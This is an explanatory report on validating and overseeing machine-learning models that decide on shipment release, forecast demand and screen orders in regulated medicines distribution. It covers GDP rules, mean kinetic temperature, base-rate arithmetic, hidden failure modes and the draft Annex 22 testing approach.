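# Validation and human oversight of machine-learning predictions in regulated distribution

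## What the models decide and which rules apply

Medicines travel from the factory to the pharmacy through wholesalers, carriers and warehouses, and many lose quality if they get too warm or freeze. Good Distribution Practice (GDP) is the set of rules for storing and transporting medicines so that they keep their quality until they are supplied. Distributors have long applied these rules with temperature loggers, tables and trained staff. Some now also use predictive models, which learn patterns from past records to estimate something nobody has measured, such as whether the vials in a box are still good or how many packs a region's pharmacies will order next month. All such models make mistakes. The main European text on distribution, the European Commission's *Guidelines on Good Distribution Practice of medicinal products for human use* (2013), has no provisions specific to such models.

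People who work on this problem disagree about what the main safeguard against those mistakes should be. Some would test the model rigorously before anyone uses it. Others would require more evidence for riskier decisions, have a qualified person approve each output, or monitor aggregate results once the model is running. Which approach seems sensible depends largely on what the model is for.

### Four uses and what their errors cost

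The decision that affects patients most directly is whether to release or reject a shipment after an excursion, a period outside the product's permitted temperature range (2 °C to 8 °C for most refrigerated medicines). Many excursions do no harm. A shipment is compromised only if the product no longer meets its specification, for instance because a vaccine has lost potency. A model for this decision takes the temperature record, the product and the route, and returns a verdict or a probability. If it releases a compromised shipment, patients get a medicine that may not work, and the pharmacist usually cannot tell by looking. If it rejects a good shipment, the distributor destroys usable stock, and someone may go without treatment if the product is scarce.

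Other models are used earlier in the journey to predict temperature or remaining shelf life. One might estimate how warm a box will get in a July heatwave on a given lane (a fixed transport route with its carrier, packaging and handover points). Another might estimate a product's remaining shelf life from the heat it has already been exposed to. If an estimate is too optimistic, the box is shipped with too little insulation, or stock with little usable life left goes to a customer who will store it for months. If it is too pessimistic, the distributor spends money on extra coolant and more expensive carriers, and writes goods off early. Food distributors can use shelf-life estimates to choose which crate leaves first. Medicines wholesalers have less freedom because, under the European Commission's guidelines, they should rotate stock by expiry date and record every exception. They can use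 a prediction as a reason to pull a pack early, but not to extend the date on its label.

Companies often adopt demand forecasting for commercial reasons. Cowling (2026) reported in *Wesfarmers leverages AI for wholesale* that the health business of the Australian conglomerate Wesfarmers would use AI for order management as it tried to contain inventory costs. But while a forecast that is too high leaves packs to expire in the warehouse, one that is too low can leave pharmacies without a medicine, which is also a public concern. In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Ensuring the efficient supply and distribution of medicines to patients* (2013, updated August 2026) gives wholesalers a part in maintaining supply and limiting shortages, alongside manufacturers and the bodies that buy medicines.

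The last use is screening orders for diversion, the leakage of medicines from legal supply into misuse or illegal sale. The EU guidelines expect wholesalers to monitor their transactions, investigate irregular sales patterns in narcotics and other dangerous substances, and report to the authorities where necessary. US law is stricter and requires wholesalers to report suspicious orders of controlled drugs. If a screening model misses a bad order, the drugs are lost from the legal supply, but if it stops a legitimate one, it delays a pharmacy's delivery and perhaps the treatment of a cancer patient who needs an opioid that day.

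### Judging an excursion without a model

Distributors already have ways of deciding whether a shipment that got too warm is still usable, and any model has to be compared with them. The first is the time-out-of-range allowance. The manufacturer stores samples at the labelled temperature and at higher ones, and measures their potency and impurities at intervals. Some manufacturers also cycle samples between warm and cold, since several short excursions may damage the product differently from one long one. The manufacturer uses these stability data to work out how long the product can spend outside its labelled range, and up to what temperature, and still meet its specification at the end of its shelf life.

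Suppose a product's allowance is 24 hours in total at up to 15 °C. A shipment arrives, and its logger has recorded 12 hours above 8 °C with a peak of 14 °C. Staff quarantine the goods and look up how much of the allowance earlier holders have used, say 9 hours on the flight from the factory. The total is 21 hours, so they can release the shipment, with 3 hours left for everyone further down the chain. If the flight had used 16 hours, the total would have been 28, and staff would refer the case to the manufacturer for assessment or reject the shipment. The difficult part is getting the inputs, because the allowance differs for each product, the wholesaler may have to ask the manufacturer for it, and the total is only right if every earlier holder kept a record.

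The second tool is mean kinetic temperature (MKT), a kind of average that gives extra weight to warm periods. It is the single constant temperature that would cause the same total degradation as the varying temperatures in the record. The formula derives from the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature, as *USP Stimuli Article on the Correct Use of Mean Kinetic Temperature* explains:

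T_K = (ΔH/R) ÷ ( −ln[ (e^(−ΔH/RT₁) + e^(−ΔH/RT₂) + … + e^(−ΔH/RTₙ)) / n ] )

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the n temperature readings in kelvin, taken at equal intervals, R is the gas constant, and ΔH is the activation energy, which determines how steeply degradation speeds up with heat. By convention ΔH is about 83 kJ per mole, which makes ΔH/R almost exactly 10,000 K.

A five-day shipment might have 120 hourly readings, 108 of them at 5 °C and 12 at 15 °C. With the conventional activation energy, degradation runs about 3.5 times as fast at 15 °C as at 5 °C. The MKT gives the warm hours more weight for this reason, so it is 6.7 °C, while the ordinary average is 6.0 °C.

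The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines in the US, uses MKT in its excursion limits. According to a summary by Sensitech, a temperature-monitoring vendor, a product in the USP's "controlled cold" category may go up to 15 °C for no more than 24 hours, provided the MKT stays at or below 8 °C and the temperature never falls below 2 °C. The shipment above would meet those conditions.

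MKT has serious limits for refrigerated goods, the worst being that it can stay within range even when a product freezes. If the 12 hours at 15 °C in the same example were instead at −5 °C, the MKT would be 4.4 °C, well inside the permitted range, although the product may have frozen solid. Freezing can ruin some vaccines and protein medicines through a process that the Arrhenius equation does not describe, so the controlled cold category needs a separate minimum of 2 °C.

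The MKT also depends on the averaging period. If the distributor adds 25 days in a 5 °C store to the five-day trip with its 12 warm hours, the MKT drops from 6.7 °C to 5.3 °C, even though the product went through the same warm hours. USP recommends calculating MKT over the time the holder had the product, or over 30 days if the exact duration is unknown. It does not allow a holder to use time in cold or cool storage to offset excursions of a room-temperature product. The conventional activation energy roughly fits many small-molecule drugs but is a poor fit for some proteins, which can unfold or clump above a certain temperature. For those products an acceptable MKT is weak evidence, and the decision should rest on the manufacturer's stability data.

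### A running example

Two numbers describe how well any method a distributor uses can sort good shipments from bad. Sensitivity is the share of bad shipments the method flags, and specificity is the share of good shipments it passes. The example that follows is invented but plausible.

A distributor sends out 10,000 refrigerated shipments a year, and 1% of them, or 100, are compromised. Its model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model flags 95 of the 100 compromised shipments and passes 5. Each of those 5 is a miss, a bad case that the model passes as acceptable. The model passes 9,405 of the 9,900 sound shipments and flags 495.

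| | Compromised | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Passed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

So the model raises 590 flags, and only 95 of them, about 16%, point to a compromised shipment. The other 84% are false alarms. This surprises people who read "95% specificity" as "95% of flags are right". The cause is the base rate, the share of shipments that are compromised to begin with. Sound shipments outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among the sound ones yields far more flags than a 95% success rate among the bad ones. In general, if p is the base rate, the share of flags that are correct is

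(sensitivity × p) ÷ [ sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) ].

The share of the same model's flags that are correct therefore varies widely between lanes. On a lane where 10% of shipments are compromised, 68% of its flags would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% on a lane where 0.1% are compromised. At the original base rate of 1%, the model would need a specificity of about 99% for half of its flags to be correct.

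Overall accuracy is a bad guide here. The model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 shipments correctly, or 95%. A program that passed every shipment would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100 compromised ones. Using the model reduces the share of compromised shipments among those passed from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

Whether 495 false alarms are tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag means automatic rejection, the distributor discards 495 sound shipments to stop 95 bad ones. This is better than releasing everything only if the harm from one compromised shipment reaching patients is more than about five times the loss from discarding one sound shipment. For a life-saving vaccine it surely is, unless the vaccine is in short supply and discarding sound doses also harms health. If a flag only sends the shipment to a person for the kind of assessment described above, staff must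 carry out 590 assessments a year, or around eleven a week.

The distributor can also move the cut-off at which the model raises a flag. Lowering it catches some of the 5 misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. No cut-off removes both kinds of error from an imperfect model, so the people who are accountable for the product should decide how to balance them.

### The rules for distributors

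Any company that trades medicines wholesale in the European Economic Area needs an authorisation from its national authority, which also inspects it. To get one, the company must comply with good distribution practice (GDP). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the guidance, sets this out in *Good distribution practice*. The requirements themselves are in the European Commission's 2013 guidelines, three parts of which are directly relevant to predictive models.

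The provisions on computerised systems come closest to covering these models. Before using such a system, a distributor should demonstrate that the system can achieve the desired results "accurately, consistently and reproducibly". The distributor should also keep an up-to-date written description of what the system does and how staff use it. A documented risk assessment determines how much validation the equipment and processes need, and they should be validated again after significant changes. Validation here means documented proof that a system does what its use requires. The meaning is fairly clear for warehouse software that tracks batch numbers, because there is one correct answer and the software should give it every time. It is much less clear for the model in the running example. That model may be perfectly consistent and reproducible and still pass five compromised shipments a year,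 and the guidelines set no error rate at which a system stops being accurate.

The transport chapter makes the supplying wholesaler responsible for keeping temperatures within acceptable limits and for being able to show that the medicines were not exposed to conditions that might have harmed them. A distributor should assess the risks of its delivery routes to decide where it needs temperature control, and have a procedure for investigating temperature excursions. Both the distributor and the recipient should be told of any excursion. The requirements are stricter for refrigerated products that a customer returns. The distributor needs documented evidence of correct storage throughout and, if there was any deviation, a risk assessment that demonstrates the product's integrity. A model's output could form part of that assessment, but the guidelines do not specify how far a distributor can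 rely on it.

A named Responsible Person answers for GDP compliance at an EU wholesale distributor. This person decides the final disposition of returned, rejected, recalled or falsified products and approves any return to saleable stock. The Responsible Person may delegate duties but not responsibilities, so a distributor may use software to sort products but cannot transfer responsibility for a bad release to the software or its vendor.

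Expectations are similar outside the EU. PIC/S (2014), the distribution guide of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, an association of medicines inspectorates, follows the EU text. WHO's *Good storage and distribution practices for medical products* covers similar topics for readers worldwide, with chapters on quality risk management, returned goods, and qualification and validation. WHO's *TRS 992* (2015) adds technical supplements on storing and moving temperature-sensitive medicines.

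The US has no single equivalent. States license wholesalers, and federal regulations set the minimum standards for those licences, including storage at the labelled temperature. If the conditions of a drug's return cast doubt on its quality, the wholesaler must destroy it or send it back to the supplier unless an investigation proves that the drug still meets its standards. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 adds electronic tracing of prescription medicines. None of these rules was written with predictive models in mind. The wholesalers' trade association has tried to fill part of this gap, though its proposals are not binding. In July 2026, according to MHL News' *Supply Chain Industry Launches Human-Centered AI Initiative*, it released an AI governance framework and a brief asking policymakers to fit AI rules around distributors' existing duties.

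### Where the AI rules stop

Europe has a detailed draft on AI in the medicines supply chain, but it covers manufacturing rather than distribution. Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is the set of rules for making medicines, while GDP covers storing and moving them afterwards. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a proposed addition to the GMP guide on testing and controlling AI models, applies to computerised systems "used in the manufacturing of medicinal products and active substances". The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which gathered comments on the draft in 2025, was addressed to stakeholders in GMP activities. A wholesaler that uses a model to release shipments is outside the draft's scope, even if the factory that made the product uses a similar model that falls within it.

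No regulator appears to have issued an AI text specific to GDP as of autumn 2026, and none seems close to doing so. EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026) covers both fields but mentions AI only in manufacturing. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), which runs to the end of 2028, sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the final text of Annex 22, "in the context of GMP". The only GDP guidance it gives a date for is a set of questions and answers on checking whether medicines are authentic. EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published ten joint principles for AI in January 2026. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków* describes them as non-binding and as covering research through production to safety monitoring, with no mention of distribution.

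Annex 22 applies to distribution only by analogy. The analogy has some support in the texts, because the GDP guidelines take their definitions of validation and qualification from the GMP guide. An inspector who wants to know what validating a model involves therefore has a reason to look at Annex 22. Practitioners already reason this way. Grote-Westrick (2026), in *Questions and Answers from the ECA Webinar "GDP Update 2026"*, called a static AI, one that does not change during use, a prerequisite for validation, and reported that AI-drafted documents had been welcome where a person reviewed and released them. These were one speaker's personal views, and they concerned paperwork rather than decisions such as whether a vaccine is fit to use. The analogy is also weaker for some uses than for others. Releasing a shipment resembles releasing a batch at a factory, but forecasting demand and screening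 orders for diversion have no obvious counterpart there.

One part of the GMP guide does cover transport. Since 2015, Annex 15, on qualification and validation, has included a section on verifying it. According to RAPS's *EU Makes Major Update to Drug Manufacturing*, manufacturers should define their routes, assess the risk from variable factors such as weather, and monitor conditions inside the vehicle for sensitive products. The planned revision would expand this section, mainly for active substances, the ingredients that give medicines their effect. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) proposes that there be more guidance on verifying their transport and that manufacturers know how the journey affects quality. It does not mention predictive models. Under the corrected timetable, a draft is due for consultation in December 2026 and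 publication is due in April 2028. In the meantime, a distributor can use the existing section as a checklist for testing a temperature model, because the model's predictions need to hold for the same routes, seasons and vehicles that the distributor would have to verify anyway.

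## How a wrong prediction can go unnoticed

The model in the running example passes 5 compromised shipments a year. We can count them only because the example is invented. A real distributor would see 590 flags and 9,410 passes, and couldn't tell which 5 of the passes were bad. Managers usually monitor a model like this on a dashboard, which shows summary figures such as the number of flags, the average forecast error or how often staff agreed with the model. Those figures can stay the same, or even improve, while the model makes wrong predictions. The table lists five ways this can happen.

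| Failure | What the dashboard shows meanwhile | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcomes | Few or no known misses | Laboratory tests on some passed and some rejected stock |
| Censored demand | Forecasts that match sales | Records of unfilled orders and time out of stock |
| Sensor and data faults | Complete, normal temperature records | A second logger, and a count of filled-in readings |
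| Changed conditions | The usual share of flags | Measured temperatures from the first shipments after the change |
| A bad subgroup | A good average | Results split by lane, product and season |

### Nobody measures most of the product

Only testing the product can show whether a prediction about a shipment was right, and this testing rarely happens. Staff destroy rejected stock and send released stock to pharmacies for use. Laboratory assays, which measure potency or purity, cost money and use up product. A patient may never learn that a vaccine did not work, let alone that it got too warm in transit.

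The distributor does have a long record of past decisions. If a developer uses these as examples of good and bad shipments, the model learns to predict staff decisions, which may not match the condition of the product. Suppose staff have always rejected boxes that peaked above 15 °C, however briefly, and, because the MKT looked fine, released boxes that froze for a few hours. The model will copy both habits. When the developer tests it against more decisions by the same staff, its mistakes about freezing will count as correct answers.

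Sensitivity is just as hard to measure. Suppose staff in the running example test all 590 flagged shipments and confirm that 95 are compromised, but test none of the shipments the model passed. The only compromised shipments they know of are ones the model flagged, so the dashboard shows a sensitivity of 100%. It would still show 100% if the model got much worse and caught only 60 of the 100 compromised shipments. The only visible change would be fewer flags, which would look like an improvement.

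Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the example of bail, where a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the accuracy of people or machines on cases without outcomes. A distributor therefore cannot simply use its experienced staff as the standard, because it has not measured their accuracy on those cases either.

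A hospital study gives an idea of how badly a model can do on them. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) took three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and trained them further to predict which patients would get a stent or bypass after cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries. The further training used emergency patients whom doctors had sent for the test.

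The researchers scored the models by how often they ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gap may come from using a different outcome for untested patients. They had no test result, so the researchers had to use serious cardiac events within 30 days instead.

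Doctors knew about symptoms and blood results that the models did not have. They were likely to order the invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else was alarming. Among tested patients, a normal ECG could therefore be associated with disease, and the models learned this association even though it did not hold for untested patients. Schubert and colleagues used a calculation with known probabilities to show that this can happen even if a model estimates the risk among tested patients perfectly.

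The same could happen in a warehouse. If staff send a box with an unremarkable temperature record to the laboratory only when it arrives crushed or wet, many of those boxes will be damaged. A model given only the temperatures may then learn to associate unremarkable records with damage. In the hospital study, models trained on heart conditions that show up clearly on an ECG performed better, at 0.680 to 0.709. This suggests that a distributor should train a temperature model on heat or freeze damage and leave out shipments that staff rejected for other reasons.

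Assays on a random sample of passed shipments would reveal misses, but rare misses take a lot of testing to find. With 5 misses among 9,410 passed shipments, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the distributor would have to test around 4,200. It can find more misses per test by testing shipments that only just passed, although this won't help with a type of damage the model cannot detect. Testing some rejected stock before destroying it would show how many flags were false alarms.

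Expert judgement is a cheaper substitute for an assay. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses medical experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes nobody could observe, and treats those estimates as imperfect. A manufacturer's stability specialists could similarly assess a sample of temperature records. Even an assay shows only whether the product complies now, not how much shelf life remains, according to *Mean kinetic temperature evaluations through simulated temperature excursions and risk assessment*.

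### A low forecast can confirm itself

Sales equal demand only while a product is in stock, so weekly sales figures make demand forecasts look easier to check than they are. Once the product runs out, the wholesaler's sales records leave out any demand it couldn't meet, and the data are called censored.

Suppose pharmacies' weekly need for a medicine alternates between 60 and 140 packs, so the average is 100. The wholesaler starts with 100 packs a week. Every two weeks it resets this number to the average of its recorded sales.

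| Fortnight | Forecast and weekly stock | Recorded sales | Average forecast error | Shortage in the busy week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 and 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 and 80 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 and 70 | 5 | 70 |

Demand stays constant in this example, but the forecast falls from 100 to 70 because each shortage lowers the next estimate. The dashboard compares forecasts with sales, so it shows the error shrinking from 20 packs to 5 while the shortage gets worse. Real wholesalers keep safety stock above the forecast, which slows the decline or prevents it. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses a related problem at airlines. An airline that reserves too few seats for high-fare customers sells fewer high-fare tickets, then estimates lower demand for them and reserves even fewer seats.

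The bias can be large in fresh-food retail. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains hourly sales and stock records from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. One neural network trained on raw sales forecast 7.37% too little overall and 11.46% too little for fast-selling products. When the researchers estimated the demand lost during stock-outs before forecasting, the bias for fast sellers fell to about 1%. For slow sellers, one correction method turned forecasts that were 1.72% too low into forecasts that were 7.78% too high. A medicines wholesaler with many slow-selling products should therefore test such a correction before relying on it.

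Weekly totals make stock-outs hard to spot. Wang and colleagues estimate that a one-day stock-out typically lowers a week's sales by only 10%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

Censored demand is also a problem in the public supply of medicines. For *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026) worked with Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency, which had allocated medicines largely with an Excel tool based on the previous three months' average. Officials said about 42% of requests from health facilities went unfilled, and some facilities had surpluses while others ran out.

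The researchers trained a new model only on records without stock-outs. This removes the censored figures but skews the data, because facilities and months with stock-outs differ from the rest. Data were also missing more often in poorer areas, so the researchers adjusted predictions for places with incomplete data towards an estimate based on the local population. Consumption in the five pilot districts rose by an estimated 19%. The researchers had to measure consumption rather than demand because facilities don't record the patients they turn away.

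Collecting more sales records of the same kind may not solve the problem. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, give the example of an item with a daily demand of either zero or one. On 40% of days demand is visible, and it is zero on half of them. On the other 60% the shelf is empty and demand is unknown. If the odds of zero demand on those days can differ from the odds on visible days by a factor of up to 11, the overall share of days without demand could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and ten more years of the same records would not narrow that range. With the costs in the example, placing an order is cheaper at one end of the range and more expensive at the other.

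Wholesalers can measure unmet demand more easily than shops can, because pharmacies usually send an order before they know whether the wholesaler can fill it. A log of unfilled orders would show much of this demand. It would understate demand when some pharmacies stop ordering a product they know is unavailable, and overstate it when others order extra during a shortage.

A zero in a sales record can mean that nobody wanted the product, that the outlet was closed, that the data feed was incomplete or that the product was out of stock. If software stores all four as "0", the model will treat them all as days when nobody wanted the product. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, gives each case a separate label.

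### Faults in the temperature record

A model that assesses temperature excursions can be wrong because the logger it relies on is in the wrong place. *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal* reports that researchers had to discard a large portion of the readings from the top of the vaccine boxes because the loggers had been outside the vaccine compartment, touching ice packs. The researchers noticed because the temperature changes didn't fit the intended position, and logbooks confirmed some of the errors. A logger touching an ice pack could show a safe temperature while the vaccines were too warm, or set off a freezing alarm when they were fine.

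Even a well-placed logger measures only one spot, and *Analysis of the Temperature Distribution in a Refrigerated Truck Body* found that temperatures in a truck varied with the position of the box. According to *A Systematic Review of Historical Temperature Data Use in Citrus Quality Assessment*, exporters may have only 3 to 5 sensors for 40 pallets. Many sensors measure the air, but the fruit warms and cools more slowly.

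*Testing ZigBee Motes for Monitoring Refrigerated Vegetable Transportation under Real Conditions* describes a shipment in which a trailer set to 0 °C averaged 5.33 °C, with readings between −3.0 °C and 8.52 °C. A dashboard showing only the trailer's setting would have displayed 0 °C throughout. Two sensors on the same device also disagreed, possibly because the electronics warmed one of them.

Clock errors are less obvious because the number of warm hours stays the same. If a logger's clock is two hours ahead, the record may show that a box was warm in the warehouse when it was actually warm in the van, and the distributor then investigates the wrong company. A model trained on such records may also link the warming to the wrong event. Comparing the logger's times with handover scans can reveal the error, especially if a box seems to arrive before it left.

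Filling gaps in the record with normal values can hide an excursion. The five-day shipment in the previous section had an MKT of 6.7 °C because of its 12 hours at 15 °C. If the logger lost its connection for exactly those 12 hours and the software filled the gap from the readings on either side, the record would show 120 hours at 5 °C and an MKT of 5.0 °C. A single power failure can cause this by stopping both the refrigeration and the transmitter. The software should mark every filled-in value, and a long gap should count as unknown.

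Sometimes a fault stops the predictions altogether. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) describes a neural network that predicted the temperature in an experimental apple cold room in Stellenbosch, South Africa, about five minutes ahead. It ran on a small computer near the sensors, an arrangement known as fog computing, so that it could keep working without the internet. Over 5,619 prediction cycles between 25 May and 18 June 2026, its average error was 0.2 °C, though it predicted sharp spikes poorly.

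The system made no predictions for 79.1 hours in total, so its availability was 86.31%. Battery trouble in the main sensor, which measured temperature and humidity, caused 18.4 hours of this downtime, a failed power cable caused 12, and a changed network address caused 48.7. Taguta and colleagues also identified a design flaw. Each prediction waited for a reading from a second sensor, which measured vibration. If that sensor failed, predictions would stop while temperature readings kept coming in, even though vibration contributed little to the predictions.

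The average error covers only the predictions that the system made, so a dashboard needs a separate count of hours without a prediction. Clock problems also made some transmission times between two devices come out negative, so the researchers left that stage out of their timing results.

### A new lane, carrier, box or season

A model can also go wrong with correct data if conditions change. For example, a model might predict the temperature inside a box from the weather forecast, the planned journey time and the type of packaging. The developer trained it on deliveries by a carrier that drove straight to the pharmacy. In June the distributor switches to a carrier whose drivers leave boxes at a depot for three hours in the afternoon. None of the model's inputs record this stop, so its predictions stay the same and are now too low. The dashboard shows the usual share of flags, and drift measures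 that compare current inputs with past ones would not detect the change either.

New packaging causes the same problem if the supplier changes the insulation but keeps the product code. A change of season does show up in the weather data, but a model trained only on deliveries from October to March has no examples from a July heatwave, and the pattern it learned may not hold at higher temperatures.

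A model can miss more compromised shipments even if it remains equally accurate. If a new carrier raises the share of compromised shipments from 1% to 3%, a model with 95% sensitivity will miss 15 a year instead of 5. In this case flags would also rise, from 590 to 770, so a manager would have some warning.

Wrong temperature predictions are fairly easy to discover, because the distributor can put temperature loggers in the first shipments after any change and compare their readings with the predictions. Predictions of potency are harder to check.

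### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

The running example's 95% sensitivity could hide poor performance on one lane. Suppose 10 of the year's 100 compromised shipments are on a winter lane, where the usual problem is freezing. If the model catches all 90 elsewhere but only 5 of these 10, its overall sensitivity is still 95%, but its sensitivity on that lane is 50%. The 5 missed shipments may all go to the same few pharmacies.

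Splitting the results by lane would reveal this if someone had tested the shipments, but small numbers make the split harder to interpret. On a lane with only two compromised shipments a year, the model would miss at least one in about 10% of years even if its true sensitivity there were 95%. The distributor may need to combine several years or group similar lanes to tell whether the misses reflect low sensitivity or chance.

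Sofat and Sodhi (2026) give an example in *Beyond Thresholds*, using simulated shipments, mostly of pasteurised milk. Their decision-support framework combines a formula for bacterial growth with a neural network that corrects it. A language model then recommends an action, such as changing the route, and explains why. They tested the framework on five 48-hour temperature profiles, with 150 runs per scenario. Its shelf-life predictions were off by 7.2 hours on average, compared with 30.9 hours for the growth formula alone.

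In the scenario with a delay at a checkpoint, however, the framework's error was 36.0 hours for milk with a reference shelf life of 84 hours. Unfamiliar conditions cannot explain this error, because the temperature profile was one of the four used to train the neural network. On the fifth profile, which the researchers kept out of training, the growth formula alone had an error of 3.9 hours, compared with 6.2 hours for the framework. The size of the average improvement is also doubtful. Elsewhere the paper reports that the formula was within 4 hours of the reference on all five profiles, which is hard to reconcile with an average error of 30.9 hours.

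The framework recommended the best action in 99.5% of runs, but a set of fixed rules that never intervened scored 90.9%, because doing nothing was usually right. Experts who reviewed 200 of the language model's explanations rated 17% of them wrong, most often because the explanation gave a single event as the cause when there had been several. A high score for actions is therefore little evidence that the explanations are correct.

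The shelf-life estimates also depended on temperatures after the 48 recorded hours. Sofat and Sodhi assumed that the temperature would stay at its last value until the journey ended and then return to 4 °C. They made this assumption for every method, so comparing the methods could not show whether it was realistic. If a shop kept the milk at 7 °C, every method would overestimate its shelf life.

A simple alarm can also miss problems. In the paper's simulation, milk at a steady 6.5 °C lost about 40% of its shelf life without triggering an 8 °C alarm. This result does not apply directly to refrigerated medicines, since 6.5 °C is within their usual range and the manufacturer's stability data should cover it.

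### Evidence from commercial operations

Neither of the two 2026 cold-chain papers can show how often such failures happen in a working business. Partway through their experiment, Taguta and colleagues moved the sensors and half the apples to a separate room, where they induced warm periods. They also left out routine loading, which would have meant more door openings and less stable temperatures. Sofat and Sodhi used no real shipments, so their results include only the disturbances they chose to simulate. Both papers are mainly about food, and neither followed goods to customers to see whether a wrong prediction led someone to release a bad product.

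The documented failures in real distribution mostly involve data and older planning methods. No machine-learning model caused the misplaced loggers in Nepal or the unfilled requests in Sierra Leone, for example. No published account appears to describe a medicines distributor whose model passed a compromised shipment. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a case would become known only if someone tested stock the distributor had already released and the company made the result public.

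## The case for testing a frozen model against fixed criteria

In everyday operation, a distributor seldom learns whether a shipment its model passed was compromised. Before the model goes into use, however, a team can collect shipments whose condition a laboratory has measured, run their temperature records through the model and count the compromised ones it misses. The main argument for putting the most effort into testing at this stage is that the team knows the right answer for every case and no patient is waiting for the medicine.

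Inspectors also know how to judge this kind of evidence. A distributor checks a new cold room before storing medicines in it, keeps the results and checks again after replacing the compressor. Drug manufacturers test new equipment first at the vendor's site and then where it will run, according to Digital Journal's account of the European proposals for AI. A model could be tested in the same two stages, first by the vendor on its own data and then by the distributor on its own shipping routes.

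The comparison with equipment works only if the model stays the same. A static model has frozen parameters. If its output is also deterministic, identical inputs always give identical results, so an inspector could rerun the test two years later and should get the same figures. If the model kept learning, the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the test.

### The European draft and its timetable

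The draft Annex 22 to the European rules for making medicines is the most detailed version of this approach. According to the European Commission, EMA's inspectors working group wrote it in cooperation with PIC/S. It covers only static models with deterministic output. It is written for manufacturers, so the examples below only illustrate how it could apply to shipments.

The text is also unfinished. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). EMA had aimed to publish the final text in late 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a 16 June meeting of its data steering group, put publication in early 2027.

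EMA scheduled an expert workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026, two weeks after that meeting (*Good manufacturing practice*). Experts were to present evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review it in private on the second. The longest slot in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was 75 minutes on validation and lifecycle management, led by a speaker from ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers. EMA expected a report from the workshop but does not appear to have published one as of autumn 2026.

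Much of the public discussion concerns adaptive and generative models, which the draft excludes from critical work, but the clauses on testing could change too. EMA planned to discuss with manufacturing experts how to align the annex with the agency's forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice.

### Deciding in advance what the model must do

Under the PIC/S text, the work starts with a written description of the model's intended use, including the data it will receive and "all common and rare variations" in them. An expert in the process is responsible for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing begins.

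The excursion model might be described as a tool used to advise on releasing three refrigerated vaccines after an excursion, on six named lanes, for journeys of 12 to 120 hours. Its inputs are hourly readings from one type of logger in the middle of the box, plus the product and packaging codes. Rare variations would include a customs delay in August and a logger that has slipped against an ice pack. The description should also list cases the model must not be used for, such as customer returns or records with a gap of more than two hours.

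Without this paperwork, nobody can tell whether a later use falls outside what the company tested. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a manufacturer whose tool for rating the risk of quality incidents was trained on data from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, where staff did not use words such as "sterile", the tool rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. The company now requires an assessment and a formal change before using the tool at any new site.

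The next step is to divide the inputs into subgroups. PIC/S suggests using characteristics such as site, equipment, product, and type and severity of defect. A distributor could split its cases by lane, vaccine and type of damage, since a model may detect heat damage well and freezing badly. On the winter lane described earlier, the model detected only half the compromised shipments. A test with ten compromised shipments from that lane would almost certainly have revealed the problem, because a model with 50% sensitivity has less than a one in a thousand chance of detecting all ten.

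The process expert then sets the acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups. At a minimum, the model must perform as well as the process it replaces. Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, interprets this as requiring a measured baseline of how well people do the job today. Few distributors can have such a baseline for excursions, because the stock that staff release is seldom tested.

A distributor could get a baseline by giving its staff the same test cases without the laboratory results. If staff catch 54 of 60 compromised shipments, their measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 80% and 96%. A cautious distributor would therefore set the model's target above 90%.

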